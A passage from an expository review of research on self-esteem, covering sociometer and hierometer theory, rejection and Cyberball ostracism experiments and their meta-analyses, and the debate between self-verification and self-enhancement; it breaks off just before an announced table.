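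Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022), in *How Does Social Status Relate to Self-Esteem and Emotion?*, added six studies with 1,719 participants. In the two surveys, people with higher status had higher self-esteem and less depression, anxiety and shame, but status was not linked to guilt. This is a reasonable pattern for a status gauge, because people of any rank can feel guilty about particular wrongs. However, the hypotheses concerned only status, so these studies do not help decide between status and inclusion.

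The same paper also challenges Leary's claim that there is no direct evidence that self-esteem causes anything. In two of the experiments, raising participants' self-esteem reduced depressed mood, anxiety and shame. Leary could reply that whatever makes people feel better about themselves may also remind them that others value them.

### Does low self-esteem make people friendlier?

The 2016 surveys also tested the theory's claim that low self-esteem prompts people to repair their relationships. Mahadevan's team reasoned that, if so, people with lower self-esteem should behave more warmly. Instead, self-esteem correlated positively with warm behaviour, at 0.25 in one survey and 0.21 in the other. It also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.48 and 0.39, as hierometer theory predicts. The team concluded that the results supported hierometer theory throughout and sociometer theory only in part.

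The result on warmth is weaker evidence against repair than it seems, because a survey that compares different people at one moment could easily miss a change within each person. Friendly people may be better liked and so have higher self-esteem, even if each of them becomes friendlier still after a rejection. Similarly, on a winter evening, houses with the heating on are probably warmer than those with it off, even though the heating came on in each because the house was cold.

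Mahadevan's team anticipated part of this objection, asking why people who always lack acceptance don't keep trying to win it if it is so important for survival. Perhaps some give up after repeated failure, and the team cites evidence that lasting exclusion makes people hostile. But a theory of repair should specify when people stop trying, and neither version does. The positive link may also have more to do with mood than with self-esteem. When the team added a measure of cheerfulness to one analysis and of calmness to the other, self-esteem no longer predicted warmth.

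### Overlapping causes and two-way effects

Status and inclusion are hard to separate in surveys because people who have one usually have the other. In the 2016 surveys, the two correlated at 0.64 and 0.63. Based on the correlations in the first survey, status and inclusion together account for about 43% of the variation in self-esteem. About 13 percentage points of this are unique to status and about 4 to inclusion. The remaining 26 or so are shared by both, so they can't be attributed to either theory. This shared portion might reflect relational value in general, or just participants' tendency to see everything about themselves favorably.

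That habit is a problem because all the answers come from the same person. If Anna feels bad about herself this week, she may assume her colleagues neither like nor respect her. Her low self-esteem would then lower both scores, and the survey would show the pattern that both theories predict. Mahadevan and colleagues reply that people judge how others see them reasonably accurately. This reduces the problem, but mood could still affect people's answers even if they are accurate on average.

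Self-esteem can also change how others actually treat a person. People with low self-esteem are less likely to start conversations and new relationships, so they may end up with fewer friends. Inclusion and self-esteem could then raise each other, and a correlation measured at a single point in time would combine the two effects.

Studies that follow people over time can partly separate sociometer theory from its rivals. Researchers measure self-esteem and acceptance at least twice, then test whether children who were better liked at the start gain more self-esteem than classmates who began with the same level, and whether children with higher self-esteem become better liked. Mahadevan and colleagues (2022) cite a 2016 study by Reitz and others in which being liked by classmates predicted later self-esteem, but self-esteem did not predict later liking. This is good support for the part of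 sociometer theory that says self-esteem tracks acceptance. Because classmates reported how well liked each child was, the result doesn't depend on children's guesses about their own popularity.

It still leaves some doubt about the cause. A boy who is getting better at football might become popular within weeks and more confident by the end of the year, even if popularity did nothing for his confidence. His classmates may also admire him more as they come to like him more, so the study can't show whether his self-esteem follows their admiration or their liking. In an earlier study of a boys' school, Fournier found that boys with a stronger reputation, measured by their prominence, respect and influence, had higher self-esteem even after he allowed for how securely they felt they belonged.

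Mahadevan's team also followed the same people over several days and found that when their status rose or fell, their self-esteem and assertiveness moved with it. Comparing each person with themselves removes lasting differences in temperament, though a good mood could still raise all three on the same day. Randomized experiments avoid both problems. In two further studies, Mahadevan and colleagues told some participants that people would like them but not admire them, told others the reverse, and looked at whose self-esteem changed.

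## Experiments on acceptance, rejection and self-esteem

Experiments that randomly assign people to be accepted or rejected can show cause and effect more clearly than surveys. But the rejection has to be staged and brief, and it usually comes from strangers.

### How experimenters stage a rejection

*Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem* (Blackhart, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 192 studies, most of them experiments. In one common design, the experimenter leaves participants out of a laboratory group. In a variation, the experimenter tells some participants that the other members' preferences decided who got in, and tells others that the selection was random. In another design, participants receive false feedback from a partner. In a third, the experimenter tells participants that they are the type of person who will end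 up alone.

Many other experiments use Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Some experimenters instead ask people to remember or imagine a rejection.

Each design also needs a comparison group. For the forecast of a lonely future, it could be people who hear that they will have rewarding relationships all their lives, that they are accident-prone, or nothing at all. Comparison with the accident-prone group shows whether any bad news would have the same effect.

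### Exclusion by choice and by chance

The classic test of sociometer theory is a pair of exclusion experiments that Leary's group published in 1995. Exclusion lowered participants' self-esteem if they thought it was for personal reasons, but not if they thought it was random. Both kinds of exclusion involve the same loss of company, so the difference seems to come from what exclusion implies about other people's opinions, which self-esteem should track if it is a gauge of acceptance. Leary's group also concluded that participants were not just changing how they presented themselves.

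However, "lowered" here could mean only "lower than in accepted people". Blackhart's team later calculated effect sizes for both experiments for their review. In the first, rejected people had much lower self-esteem than accepted people (d of about 0.84). In the second, the difference was smaller (d of about 0.46), and rejected people scored no lower than participants who received no feedback. Acceptance may have raised self-esteem while rejection left it unchanged.

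The first experiment could help settle this because participants excluded at random learned nothing about what the others thought of them, so they could have served as a neutral group. But the review compares rejected people in that experiment only with accepted ones.

### People who say they don't care

*The invalidity of disclaimers about the effects of social feedback on self-esteem* (Leary, Gallagher and colleagues, 2003) describes two experiments on people who insisted that their self-esteem did not depend on others' opinions. The experiments compared how approval and disapproval affected them with how it affected people who admitted that their self-esteem did. In a press release from Wake Forest University (2003), Leary said that approval and disapproval affected the feelings of "virtually everyone", including those who firmly denied it.

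The experiments are good evidence that people misjudge whether acceptance and rejection affect their self-esteem. They are weaker evidence that "virtually everyone" is affected, because a group's average can change even if some members are unaffected.

Park and Crocker (2008) propose that disapproval hurts people more the more their self-worth depends on others' approval. This could be true even if nearly everyone reacts to disapproval, since some people might react more than others. But psychologists usually measure this dependence by asking people about it, and Leary's experiments give a reason to distrust the answers.

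It is also unclear whether people with low trait self-esteem react more strongly. *Personality moderators of reactions to interpersonal rejection* (Nezlek, Kowalski and colleagues, 1997) used the choice-or-chance design and found that they did, and that people who scored high on depression did too. But in the four experiments of *Calibrating the sociometer*, trait self-esteem did not affect how people reacted to feedback.

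In those four experiments, how participants felt about themselves also followed an S-shaped curve as evaluations went from bad to good. A slightly better evaluation made a big difference in the middle of the curve and little difference at either end. Participants imagined another person's response in three of the experiments and received real evaluations in the fourth. The curve is more specific than Leary's verbal description of the gauge.

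### Two meta-analyses with opposite conclusions

In 2009 two teams pooled experiments on rejection and seemed to disagree about whether it lowers self-esteem. Gerber and Wheeler (2009) covered 88 studies in *On being rejected* and concluded that rejection lowers both self-esteem (d = −0.70) and mood (d = −0.50). Blackhart's team concluded that rejected people's self-esteem was no different from that of neutral controls, and that acceptance raised self-esteem.

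The results are closer than the conclusions. Blackhart's team reports a transformed correlation, written zr, instead of d. If the two groups are equal in size, then:

r = tanh(zr), and d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For example, a zr of 0.30 converts to an r of about 0.29 and a d of about 0.61. The table shows the team's main results for the experiments after this conversion, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

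| Difference | Self-esteem (d) | Mood (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted people above rejected people | 0.65 (43) | 0.71 (87) |
| Neutral controls above rejected people | 0.06 (15) | 0.53 (44) |
| Accepted people above neutral controls | 0.55 (8) | 0.34 (17) |
| All comparison groups above rejected people | 0.61 (72) | 0.55 (165) |

With all the comparison groups pooled, Blackhart's team found effect sizes of 0.61 for self-esteem and 0.55 for mood, close to Gerber and Wheeler's 0.70 and 0.50. The two teams roughly agree on how much rejected people differ from everyone else, but disagree about whether rejection caused the difference in self-esteem.

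Suppose accepted people average 5.5 on a self-esteem scale and rejected people average 5.0. If people who got no feedback average 5.5, rejection lowered self-esteem by half a point and acceptance had no effect. If they average 5.0, acceptance raised self-esteem by half a point and rejection had no effect. The gap between accepted and rejected people is the same in both cases, so an experiment without a neutral group cannot distinguish them. Most of the self-esteem comparisons that Blackhart's team found were between rejected and accepted people. If the same is true of Gerber and Wheeler's studies, their −0.70 could be a real difference between the two groups even if rejection did not lower self-esteem.

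### How solid is the missing drop?

The claim that rejection leaves self-esteem unchanged is based on only 15 comparisons. Their average has a standard error of 0.06 on the zr scale, so the 95% interval for d runs from about −0.2 to 0.3. A small drop is therefore possible.

In one of the largest of these comparisons, an unpublished study by Blackhart with 212 participants, rejected people had *higher* self-esteem than neutral controls (zr = −0.24). With so few comparisons, a study of that size can noticeably lower the average.

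More than a dozen of the 72 self-esteem results in the review are also exactly 0.00, including several comparisons with neutral controls. Real data rarely produce so many exact zeros, so the team probably entered zero when a paper reported only that a difference was not significant. Meta-analysts often do this, but it pulls the estimate towards zero if some of those papers found small drops.

The result also depended on who ran the experiments. The average gap in self-esteem between rejected people and all others, converted to d, was about 0.9 in studies by Leary's group and by Kipling Williams's group, which studies ostracism. It was about 0.55 in studies by independent researchers and −0.1 in those by Roy Baumeister, Jean Twenge and their colleagues. Baumeister also co-wrote the review.

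Blackhart's team attributes this to methods, noting that Baumeister's group often used explicit rejection and forecasts of a lonely future. That doesn't fit the review's averages, since both methods produced slightly larger effects than average. A better explanation, which the team also suggests, is that Baumeister's group more often compared rejection with neutral controls, and such comparisons show little effect. The experimenter also often delivered the bad news in these studies, which may matter. Across the review, rejection affected self-esteem much less when the experimenter delivered it (d of about 0.3) than when the rejecter did (about 0.75).

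### The rejoinder to Gerber and Wheeler

In *Social Rejection, Control, Numbness, and Emotion*, Baumeister, DeWall and Vohs (2009) accused Gerber and Wheeler of leaving out results that did not suit them. A 2005 paper that Baumeister and DeWall co-wrote had six experiments that measured emotion, and Gerber and Wheeler included only the three with significant effects on emotion. They also left out a 2002 paper with many null results on mood. They included a single-item measure that showed a difference in one experiment from a 2003 paper, but not a standard mood questionnaire from the same experiment that showed none.

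Baumeister and his co-authors calculate that chance would produce the selection from the 2005 paper only once in 64 times, assuming each experiment had an even chance of being included. Given that three of the six were included, the chance that they would be exactly the three significant ones is one in 20. This is weaker evidence of bias, though the other omissions also suggest it.

The bias may have been unintentional. The rejoinder itself suggests that Gerber and Wheeler may have used only results with published averages, and journal editors often ask authors to cut the details of null results. Blackhart's probable zeros could be a response to the same missing details. If so, the missing details pushed Gerber and Wheeler's estimates up and Blackhart's down.

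The omissions that Baumeister and his co-authors list all concern mood, so they show that Gerber and Wheeler's figure for mood may be too high, but not how much the same practice affected the figure for self-esteem.

### Do rejected people go numb?

The argument about mood concerned Baumeister's hypothesis that people often first respond to rejection with emotional numbness, similar to shock after an injury. Gerber and Wheeler concluded that this was wrong because rejection lowered mood and did not flatten people's emotions. The main objection in the rejoinder is that they mistook feeling worse for feeling bad. In several experiments they used, rejected people rated their mood between 4.0 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 7 (good), at or just above the midpoint.

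The rejoinder is right on this point. Blackhart's team converted mood ratings from many studies to a scale from −10 to +10. Rejected people averaged 1.6, neutral controls 3.1 and accepted people 3.5. On average, rejected participants were less cheerful than the others but not distressed.

But an average near the midpoint doesn't show that people felt nothing. Half the participants might have been upset and the other half unbothered. Even one person's rating of 4 could mean either no feelings or mixed ones.

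Measuring positive and negative feelings separately is a better test of numbness, which should reduce both. In Blackhart's data, rejected people reported slightly more of both than neutral controls, though neither difference was significant. The team therefore declined to endorse numbness, but noted that the results were closer to it than to open distress. Baumeister co-wrote both that cautious conclusion and the rejoinder, which claims that it is hard to imagine better confirmation of numbness than averages of 4.

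Baumeister and his co-authors also observe that participants report more distress when asked how they felt during the rejection than when asked how they feel now. They think people remember what they expect rejection to feel like. In a study they cite, participants who only imagined being excluded predicted that they would be extremely upset, while those who were excluded reported feeling neutral. But participants could also have felt a brief pang that faded before the experimenter asked about their current feelings. Repeated measurements from the first seconds onward would help to distinguish these explanations.

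### What this means for the gauge

Gerber and Wheeler conclude that self-esteem falls after rejection, as sociometer theory predicts. They also suggest why rejected people are sometimes friendlier and sometimes more hostile. Rejection lowered people's sense of control (d = 1.16) more than their sense of belonging (d = 0.69). When people could regain control only by sacrificing belonging, they tended to behave antisocially. When they had no way to regain control, they behaved more helpfully. On this account, rejected people sometimes try to restore their sense of control rather than the relationship.

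This explanation depends on which behaviours Gerber and Wheeler counted as taking control, and the rejoinder gives some strange examples. They counted sitting still as exerting control, but did not count getting up to collect spilled pencils. They also counted uncooperative choices in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Someone who has just been rejected might refuse to cooperate out of distrust or anger, without wanting control.

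Blackhart's result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Leary expects people to be especially sensitive to a loss of acceptance, but in these experiments self-esteem rose after acceptance and hardly changed after rejection. If self-esteem hardly changes when people are rejected, it is of little use as a warning that they are losing acceptance.

Blackhart's team suggests that people defend themselves against isolated rejections. Anna might decide that a stranger who didn't choose her had poor judgement, but accept praise from the next one. The team admits it has no direct evidence for this. However, an article from SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes research in which people who could detach their self-worth from negative feedback were better protected against it. Such defences would explain why self-esteem didn't drop, but they would also mean that self-esteem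 partly measures how well a person explains rejection away.

The effect of rejection on self-esteem could instead be delayed. Participants who relived a past rejection had much lower self-esteem than comparison groups (d of about 1.6), perhaps because they had had time to understand what it meant. But this figure comes from only three comparisons, two of them with people who recalled rejecting someone else, and none with neutral controls. Participants may also have chosen especially painful memories. Outside the laboratory, people who are often rejected tend to have lower self-esteem, with a correlation of about 0.28 across 28 studies, but low self-esteem could also lead to rejection.

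The S-shaped curve offers a simpler explanation. If receiving no feedback from a stranger already puts people near the flat lower end, an outright rejection can lower their self-esteem only a little, while acceptance can raise it a lot. The gauge would then be working normally, and a close friend's rejection might still lower Anna's self-esteem sharply because she starts much higher on the curve with a friend. Most laboratory experiments cannot test this because they use strangers.

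Rejected people felt worse than neutral controls, so mood may be a better candidate for the warning signal than self-esteem. But Blackhart's team reports that emotion almost never explained what rejected people did next, even in experiments where their behaviour changed substantially. In Leary's loop, people act because they feel worse about themselves. Testing that step would require measuring self-esteem after the rejection and before the attempt at repair, then checking whether the people whose self-esteem fell most also tried hardest.

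## Ostracism by strangers, computers and despised groups

In Cyberball, the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant, who has to work out what that means rather than being told outright that nobody picked them as a partner. Psychologists call being ignored and excluded in this way ostracism. Because experimenters can tell participants almost anything about the other players, they can use the game to test the limits of sociometer theory. If self-esteem tracks how much other people value someone, exclusion by a computer program shouldn't affect it, since a program doesn't value anyone.

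### A game of Cyberball

Kipling Williams based the game on an experiment with a real ball, which he describes in *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007). Two actors and a participant wait for the experimenter to come back. One actor notices a ball and starts tossing it around. After everyone has had a few throws, the actors stop throwing to the participant or looking at them, and play on enthusiastically for about four minutes. The computer version needs no actors, and Williams hoped it would upset people less.

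Suppose Anna takes part. The experimenter tells her that the study is about mental visualisation and that she will play with two people over the internet, though the program actually controls both of them. The experimenter adds that it doesn't matter who throws or catches, as long as she uses the game to picture the players, the setting and even the temperature. This cover story is meant to stop her from worrying that not getting the ball will spoil her performance.

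In a typical game of 30 throws, Player 2 might throw to Anna first. She throws back, Player 2 throws to Player 3, Player 3 throws to Anna, and she returns the ball. The remaining 25 throws all go between Players 2 and 3. If the experimenter had assigned her to be included, she would have caught the ball about ten times. The game rarely lasts more than five minutes.

Participants then fill in a questionnaire, which usually includes a check that they noticed what happened. The University of Melbourne's *What Just Happened*, for instance, asked 124 participants for a percentage. The main questions cover mood and four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and "meaningful existence", roughly the sense that one matters. Anna might rate how far she agrees that playing the game made her feel insecure. Most of the early questions are about how she felt *during* the game, though she answers them afterwards.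 Later ones may be about how she feels now.

Williams reports that answers about the four needs usually correlate highly, and he sees little reason to separate them. This is convenient for measuring distress, but it makes Cyberball an imprecise test of sociometer theory, because a low total score could reflect lower self-esteem or only a brief bad mood.

### A fast alarm and a slower appraisal

Williams's explanation, the need-threat model, starts from the argument that losing the group's protection probably meant death for our ancestors, while wrongly suspecting exclusion caused them only some needless worry. Evolution should therefore have favoured a detector that gives many false alarms and few misses, much as people put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they make toast.

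The model has three stages. In the reflexive stage, any sign of ostracism causes pain, sadness and anger and threatens the four needs, whoever is responsible. In the reflective stage, the person considers who excluded them and why, and tries to restore the most threatened need. Williams expects a threat to belonging or self-esteem to make people friendlier, and a threat to control or meaningful existence to make them more provocative or aggressive. If ostracism continues for months or years, people enter a third stage of resignation, with helplessness and depression. Experimenters can't ethically produce this stage in a laboratory.

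Leary's gauge tracks relational value, so it needs some information about who the other person is, whereas the alarm in Williams's reflexive stage needs only a sign of exclusion. Williams's model therefore predicts that the source of the exclusion matters little at first and more later.

### The size of the effect

*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball experiments with 11,869 participants. Williams was a co-author, but the team registered its hypotheses and selection rules in advance. The researchers used the first and last outcomes in each experiment as rough stand-ins for the reflexive and reflective stages.

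On the first measure, excluded people scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included people (d = −1.36, 95% interval −1.54 to −1.18). If scores follow a bell curve, about 91% of included people scored better than the average excluded person. On the last measure, roughly five minutes after the game, that share was about 78%, and the effect was smaller but still fairly large (d = −0.76, −0.91 to −0.61).

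These effects are larger than most in the research on explicit rejection, but the comparison is always with people who received a fair share of throws, so part of the difference could come from the pleasure of inclusion, as in the earlier experiments. The results also varied a great deal. Most of the variation remained even among 19 very similar experiments with three players, 30 throws and immediate ratings of needs, where the average d was −2.05. Smaller experiments tended to find larger initial effects. Hartgerink's team doubts that unpublished failures explain this, because an effect so large is hard to miss.

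The time between the game and the last measure did not predict the size of the effect, which is unexpected if people recover over that time. But the team mostly had to estimate the time by counting questions and allowing six seconds for each. Other researchers have found full recovery within five to ten minutes, and Zadro's group found that socially anxious people took longer, with a difference still present after 45 minutes.

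Hartgerink's team also tested the claim that the first reaction does not depend on circumstances. In 52 experiments, researchers had varied something besides exclusion, such as the group the other players came from. On average, this second factor changed the effect of exclusion by 0.46 standard deviations on the first measure and by about 0.2 on the last. Williams predicted the opposite pattern, but the intervals overlap and publication bias may have inflated the first figure.

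Williams's prediction concerned only the four needs, and whether the results support it depends on which experiments are counted. With all measures of needs included, the change was 0.39 at first and 0.77 later, as he predicted. When the team kept only experiments that asked first about feelings during the game and last about current feelings, the figures were 0.37 and 0.13, and the later one came from eight experiments. The team calculated that a proper test would need 2,186 participants, but the average experiment of this kind had 110.

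### Computers, Klan sympathisers and costly throws

The best-known evidence for an undiscriminating alarm comes from attempts to make exclusion meaningless. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go*, told some participants that they were playing with people and others that they were playing with a computer. Exclusion by the computer was about as unpleasant as exclusion by people. In a second experiment, they also told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script. This should have removed any suspicion of malice, but exclusion still hurt about as much. However, the 77 participants were split among eight combinations of conditions, with only about ten people in each.

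Gonsalkorale and Williams (2007) varied the players' politics instead. Australian participants believed that the other players shared their political leanings, supported the main rival party, or leaned towards the views of the Australian Ku Klux Klan. Exclusion lowered all four needs and worsened mood, and it was no less unpleasant when it came from the Klan sympathisers. However, the Klan was the only group that excluded participants rated more negatively than included participants did. This fits the idea that people first react to exclusion regardless of its source and consider the source later.

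Fayant, Muller and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Is ostracism by a despised outgroup really hurtful* (2014). They suspected that the usual questionnaire might miss a difference, so they added a more direct measure of whether exclusion had hurt. They then combined their results with those of Gonsalkorale and Williams in a small meta-analysis, and the effect of exclusion was not significantly smaller when it came from a despised group.

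In a 2006 study by van Beest and Williams, participants lost 50 cents each time they received the ball, so excluded players kept more money than included players. The excluded players still felt worse. Williams reports the same result when the ball was a bomb that would supposedly explode and "kill" whoever was holding it. Van Beest, Williams and van Dijk (2011) call this version a death game in *Cyberbomb*.

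The table gives the first-measure results that Hartgerink's team lists for these experiments. The undated entry under Fayant's name is probably the replication. "Effect" is the effect of exclusion in the standard condition, and "change" is how much the unlikely source or the cost changed that effect. The table omits the direction of the change because the team's plus and minus signs depend on what each experiment's researchers had predicted.

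| Experiment | What should have softened exclusion | Participants | Effect (d) | Size of change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zadro and colleagues, first | Playing a computer | 62 | −1.63 | 0.11 ± 1.1 |
| Zadro and colleagues, second | Computer or scripted players | 77 | −1.75 | 0.29 ± 1.0 |
| Gonsalkorale and Williams | Despised group | 97 | −1.31 | 0.49 ± 1.1 |
| Fayant and colleagues | Despised group | 60 | −2.04 | 0.22 ± 1.2 |
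| Van Beest and Williams, first | Throws that cost money | 135 | −1.29 | 0.10 ± 0.7 |
| Van Beest and Williams, second | Throws that cost money | 111 | −2.11 | 0.09 ± 0.9 |

(Hartgerink's team labels its measures of uncertainty as standard errors, but they are far too small for samples of this size and match squared standard errors. The margins here use their square roots.)

The margins of error are very wide. The data from Zadro's first experiment are consistent with exclusion by a computer hurting exactly as much as exclusion by people, but also with an effect of only about 0.6 instead of 1.63. The comparison of the Klan with other groups is no more precise, and Fayant's replication is too small to settle the question. Still, it would be surprising if chance had masked a large reduction in all six results. It seems fair to conclude that exclusion by an unlikely source hurts, and probably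 not much less than exclusion by ordinary strangers, but the data don't establish that the two are equally painful.

More recent work on political opponents has focused on what excluded people do next. AuBuchon and Stock (2025) had 135 young American adults play with people from the other political side, who included some participants and excluded the rest. They then ran a second study of 316 people. The main result, according to the headline of a PsyPost article, was that feeling politically excluded heightens antisocial tendencies. Since everyone in the first study played with opponents, it can't show whether exclusion by allies would have hurt more.

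The computer in Zadro's experiments was a silent program in a ball game. The experiments did not test how people react when a robot in the room, or a chatbot that has been talking to them, leaves them out.

### An alarm or a dull, unfair game?

Boredom and unmet expectations predict the same results, even though the unlikely sources of exclusion were supposed to rule out such ordinary explanations. An excluded player spends several minutes watching two cartoon figures throw a ball, which is just as boring whether the figures belong to a computer or to Klan sympathisers. Similarly, if Anna expects ten throws and gets two, her prediction error is −8 throws, whoever is throwing. The questionnaire adds to the problem, because an excluded player who reports having had little control over the game may simply be describing it accurately.

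The best evidence against the boredom explanation is an experiment by Law and Williams that Williams summarises briefly. They removed the human features from a game like Cyberball and did not ask participants to visualise anything. Being left out then distressed only the participants who came up with the idea that something was acting on purpose. This game should be at least as dull as the ordinary one, so boredom alone doesn't explain the usual effect. However, Williams gives no numbers, and the result is worth replicating with a large sample.

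It also complicates the alarm account, because an alarm that responds to the slightest hint of exclusion should perhaps have responded here too. A more modest version would be that the alarm responds only when people see the other players as agents of some kind, but that people don't need to care who those agents are. Participants who play against a computer may know that it is a computer and still imagine someone throwing the ball, especially when the experimenter has just asked them to.

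Surprise is easier to test than boredom because experimenters can surprise people with too many throws as well as too few. In *Cyberostracism* (2000), the first paper on Cyberball, Williams and his co-authors recruited 1,486 people from 62 countries over the internet. Some got the ball only twice, and others got a sixth of the throws, a fair share, or more than a fair share. Distress rose steadily as the share fell, and people who got more than a fair share felt best. So a departure from the expected share is not unpleasant in itself, and people must at least care about its direction, as they do with a reward. Boredom could produce the same pattern, since players with more throws have more to do.

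Researchers can also change what people expect. If exclusion hurts because it is unexpected, people who expect it should mind it less. They may in many situations, but some experiments suggest the reason is that expected exclusion also tends to fit the social norm. Exclusion hurt less when participants accepted a norm of competitive play, and the norm mattered more than the expectation. On this view, people react to a broken rule about taking turns, which a computer, or a player whose throws cost money, can break as easily as anyone else.

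Participants may also report distress because they have guessed what the study is about. The results with unlikely sources of ostracism are mildly reassuring, since most people would probably guess that a computer shouldn't hurt their feelings. Measures that don't rely on self-report would help more. Zadro measured participants' heart activity and circulation during the game and found some evidence of higher blood pressure during exclusion, but not the consistent bodily pattern that researchers associate with threat. Hartgerink's team found weaker effects on measures involving other people, such as donations or aggression, than on people's reports about themselves. That could mean that participants exaggerate in questionnaires, or that people who feel equally bad behave differently.

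## Which feedback people choose to hear

Participants in the rejection experiments had no say in what they heard about themselves, but in ordinary life people have some, because they choose their friends and decide which colleagues to ask for an opinion. The social psychologist William Swann thinks many people don't go to whoever admires them most, as they would if they simply wanted as much approval as possible.

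### Two hypotheses about what people want

According to the self-enhancement hypothesis, people want favourable feedback about themselves. In *Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides and Gregg (2008) use the term "self-enhancement" for an observed effect, an ongoing process, a personality trait and an underlying motive. Only the motive concerns what people want. For example, someone could remember compliments better than insults, an observed effect, without ever seeking compliments.

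According to the self-verification hypothesis, people want feedback that confirms what they already believe about themselves, even if the belief is unflattering. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, explain that people form a view of themselves from how others treat them and use it to predict how others will behave and to decide what to do. Suppose Anna has long believed that she is a poor speaker, so she avoids large audiences and rehearses more than her colleagues. If Tom calls her a gifted speaker, she must either rethink her belief and her habits or conclude that Tom is wrong.

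| | Person with a positive self-view | Person with a negative self-view |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Prefers praise | Prefers praise |
| Self-verification | Prefers praise | Prefers criticism |

The predictions differ only for people with negative self-views. Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. Researchers who don't measure self-views may therefore find a general preference for praise and attribute it to self-enhancement, even though the praise also matched what most participants already believed about themselves.

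Researchers usually measure self-enhancement by how much participants overall prefer praise, and self-verification by how much stronger that preference is among people with positive self-views. The self-verification test is easier to pass than it appears from the table. Suppose 90% of people with positive self-views choose praise, and so do 60% of an equally large group with negative self-views. The correlation between self-view and choice is then about 0.35, which counts as clear self-verification even though most people with negative self-views chose praise.

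### Choosing between an admirer and a critic

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) asked people with positive and negative self-views whether they would rather meet an evaluator with a favourable impression of them or one with an unfavourable impression. Participants thought aloud into a tape recorder as they chose. *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) reports that people with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator and people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one, which matches the self-verification row of the table.

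One participant with low self-esteem liked the favourable evaluation but doubted its accuracy, and chose the critic, who "seems to know more about me". *The Trouble with Change* uses this remark to argue that such people are torn rather than masochistic, since a masochist would enjoy the criticism. Across the recordings, concerns about knowledge and predictability best explained why people with negative self-views chose the critic. People with positive self-views seemed to want both confirmation and praise.

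Leary's experiments on people who denied caring about approval showed that stated reasons can be wrong. Thinking aloud reduces this problem because participants don't have to reconstruct their reasons afterwards, but they may still have been justifying a choice they made on other grounds.

The size of the effect is also unclear. Kwang and Swann list a self-verification correlation of only 0.13 for the first 1992 study, which had 81 participants. That gives a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.34, so the study alone would prove little. They list the same correlation and sample size for a different study in the row above, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

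The case for self-verification therefore depends more on replications. Swann counts more than a dozen from different laboratories, covering both sexes and self-views about particular qualities as well as general worth. People preferred the evaluator who agreed with their view of themselves even when they could join a different experiment instead. The preference was stronger when people held their self-views firmly.

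### When people choose in a hurry

Anna can enjoy a compliment as soon as she recognises it as one. She also has to recall her view of herself and compare the compliment with it to notice that they conflict. Swann's group reasoned that people with negative self-views should be drawn to praise like everyone else if they have no time or attention for the comparison.

The researchers rushed some participants and had others rehearse a phone number while they chose a partner. Under these conditions, participants with negative self-views became less inclined to choose the critic. Once they could think freely, they switched to evaluators who agreed with their self-views. Hixon and Swann (1993) treat this as support for the idea that people must be able to consult their self-views to choose someone who confirms them.

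*The Trouble with Change* describes three phases in how people respond to feedback. They first like favourable feedback, then prefer feedback that agrees with their self-view, and finally weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each option. The order of the first two phases is testable, because people who choose quickly should prefer favourable feedback more often than people who take longer. The third phase is harder to test, because almost any choice might seem worthwhile to someone.

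In *The self and identity negotiation* (2005), Swann presents the hurried choices as direct evidence that the preference is caused by self-views themselves rather than by something that merely accompanies them. The argument is good because a brief distraction is unlikely to change a person's social skills or past experience. However, distraction may also make people choose more randomly, which would weaken any preference. This explanation can be ruled out only if distracted participants with negative self-views chose the admirer clearly more than half the time.

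### Depression and the wish for bad news

People with depression often have very negative views of themselves, so self-verification should be easiest to find among them. In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) used a clinical interview and questionnaires to sort participants into depressed, low-self-esteem and high-self-esteem groups, then offered them favourable or unfavourable feedback. *The Trouble with Change* reports that depressed people sought negative evaluations more often than people with low self-esteem did.

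Kwang and Swann later noted that this difference was not significant (z = 1.5) and combined the two groups. The combined group still differed from people with high self-esteem (r = 0.36). Self-views had a stronger effect on which feedback participants thought was accurate (r = 0.76).

Depressed people seek reassurance as well as criticism. *Caught in the Crossfire* followed students and their roommates for five weeks. Depressed students reported seeking more reassurance and more negative feedback than other students did. Those who sought a lot of both were at the greatest risk of a poor evaluation from their roommates, though the design can't show that the requests themselves caused the poor evaluations.

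More recent studies extend the idea beyond the choice of feedback. *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect* (Hart, Cease and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered studies in which people with more severe depression reconstructed their past to seem more depressed. In *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, Arens and Stangier (2020) argue that people with clinical depression pursue sadness partly to sustain their sense of who they are. Both results can be explained without such a motive, since low mood makes sad memories easier to recall and may make sad music or films seem more fitting.

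### Sedikides and the case for self-enhancement

*Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process* (Sedikides, 1993) compared self-enhancement and self-verification with a third motive, self-assessment, the wish for accurate self-knowledge. Participants chose questions to ask themselves about whether they had certain personality traits, which were positive or negative and central or peripheral. Some questions could reveal more than others about whether a person had the trait, and some were more likely to confirm that they had it.

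Participants chose more revealing questions about central positive traits than about central negative ones, and were more likely to confirm that they had the positive ones. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement was the strongest motive, followed by self-verification. In *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004) also rank self-enhancement first.

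Kwang and Swann object that five of the six studies did not measure what participants already believed about themselves. If Anna avoids confirming that she is unkind, she may be protecting her self-esteem, or she may believe that she is kind. Sedikides acknowledged that a proper test of self-verification would need to measure those beliefs. The one study that measured them found nearly equal correlations, 0.50 for self-enhancement and 0.46 for self-verification.

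### The 2010 meta-analysis

Kwang and Swann pooled the studies that measured self-views and could compare the two motives. The table shows the average correlations after Kwang and Swann excluded studies with unsuitable designs.

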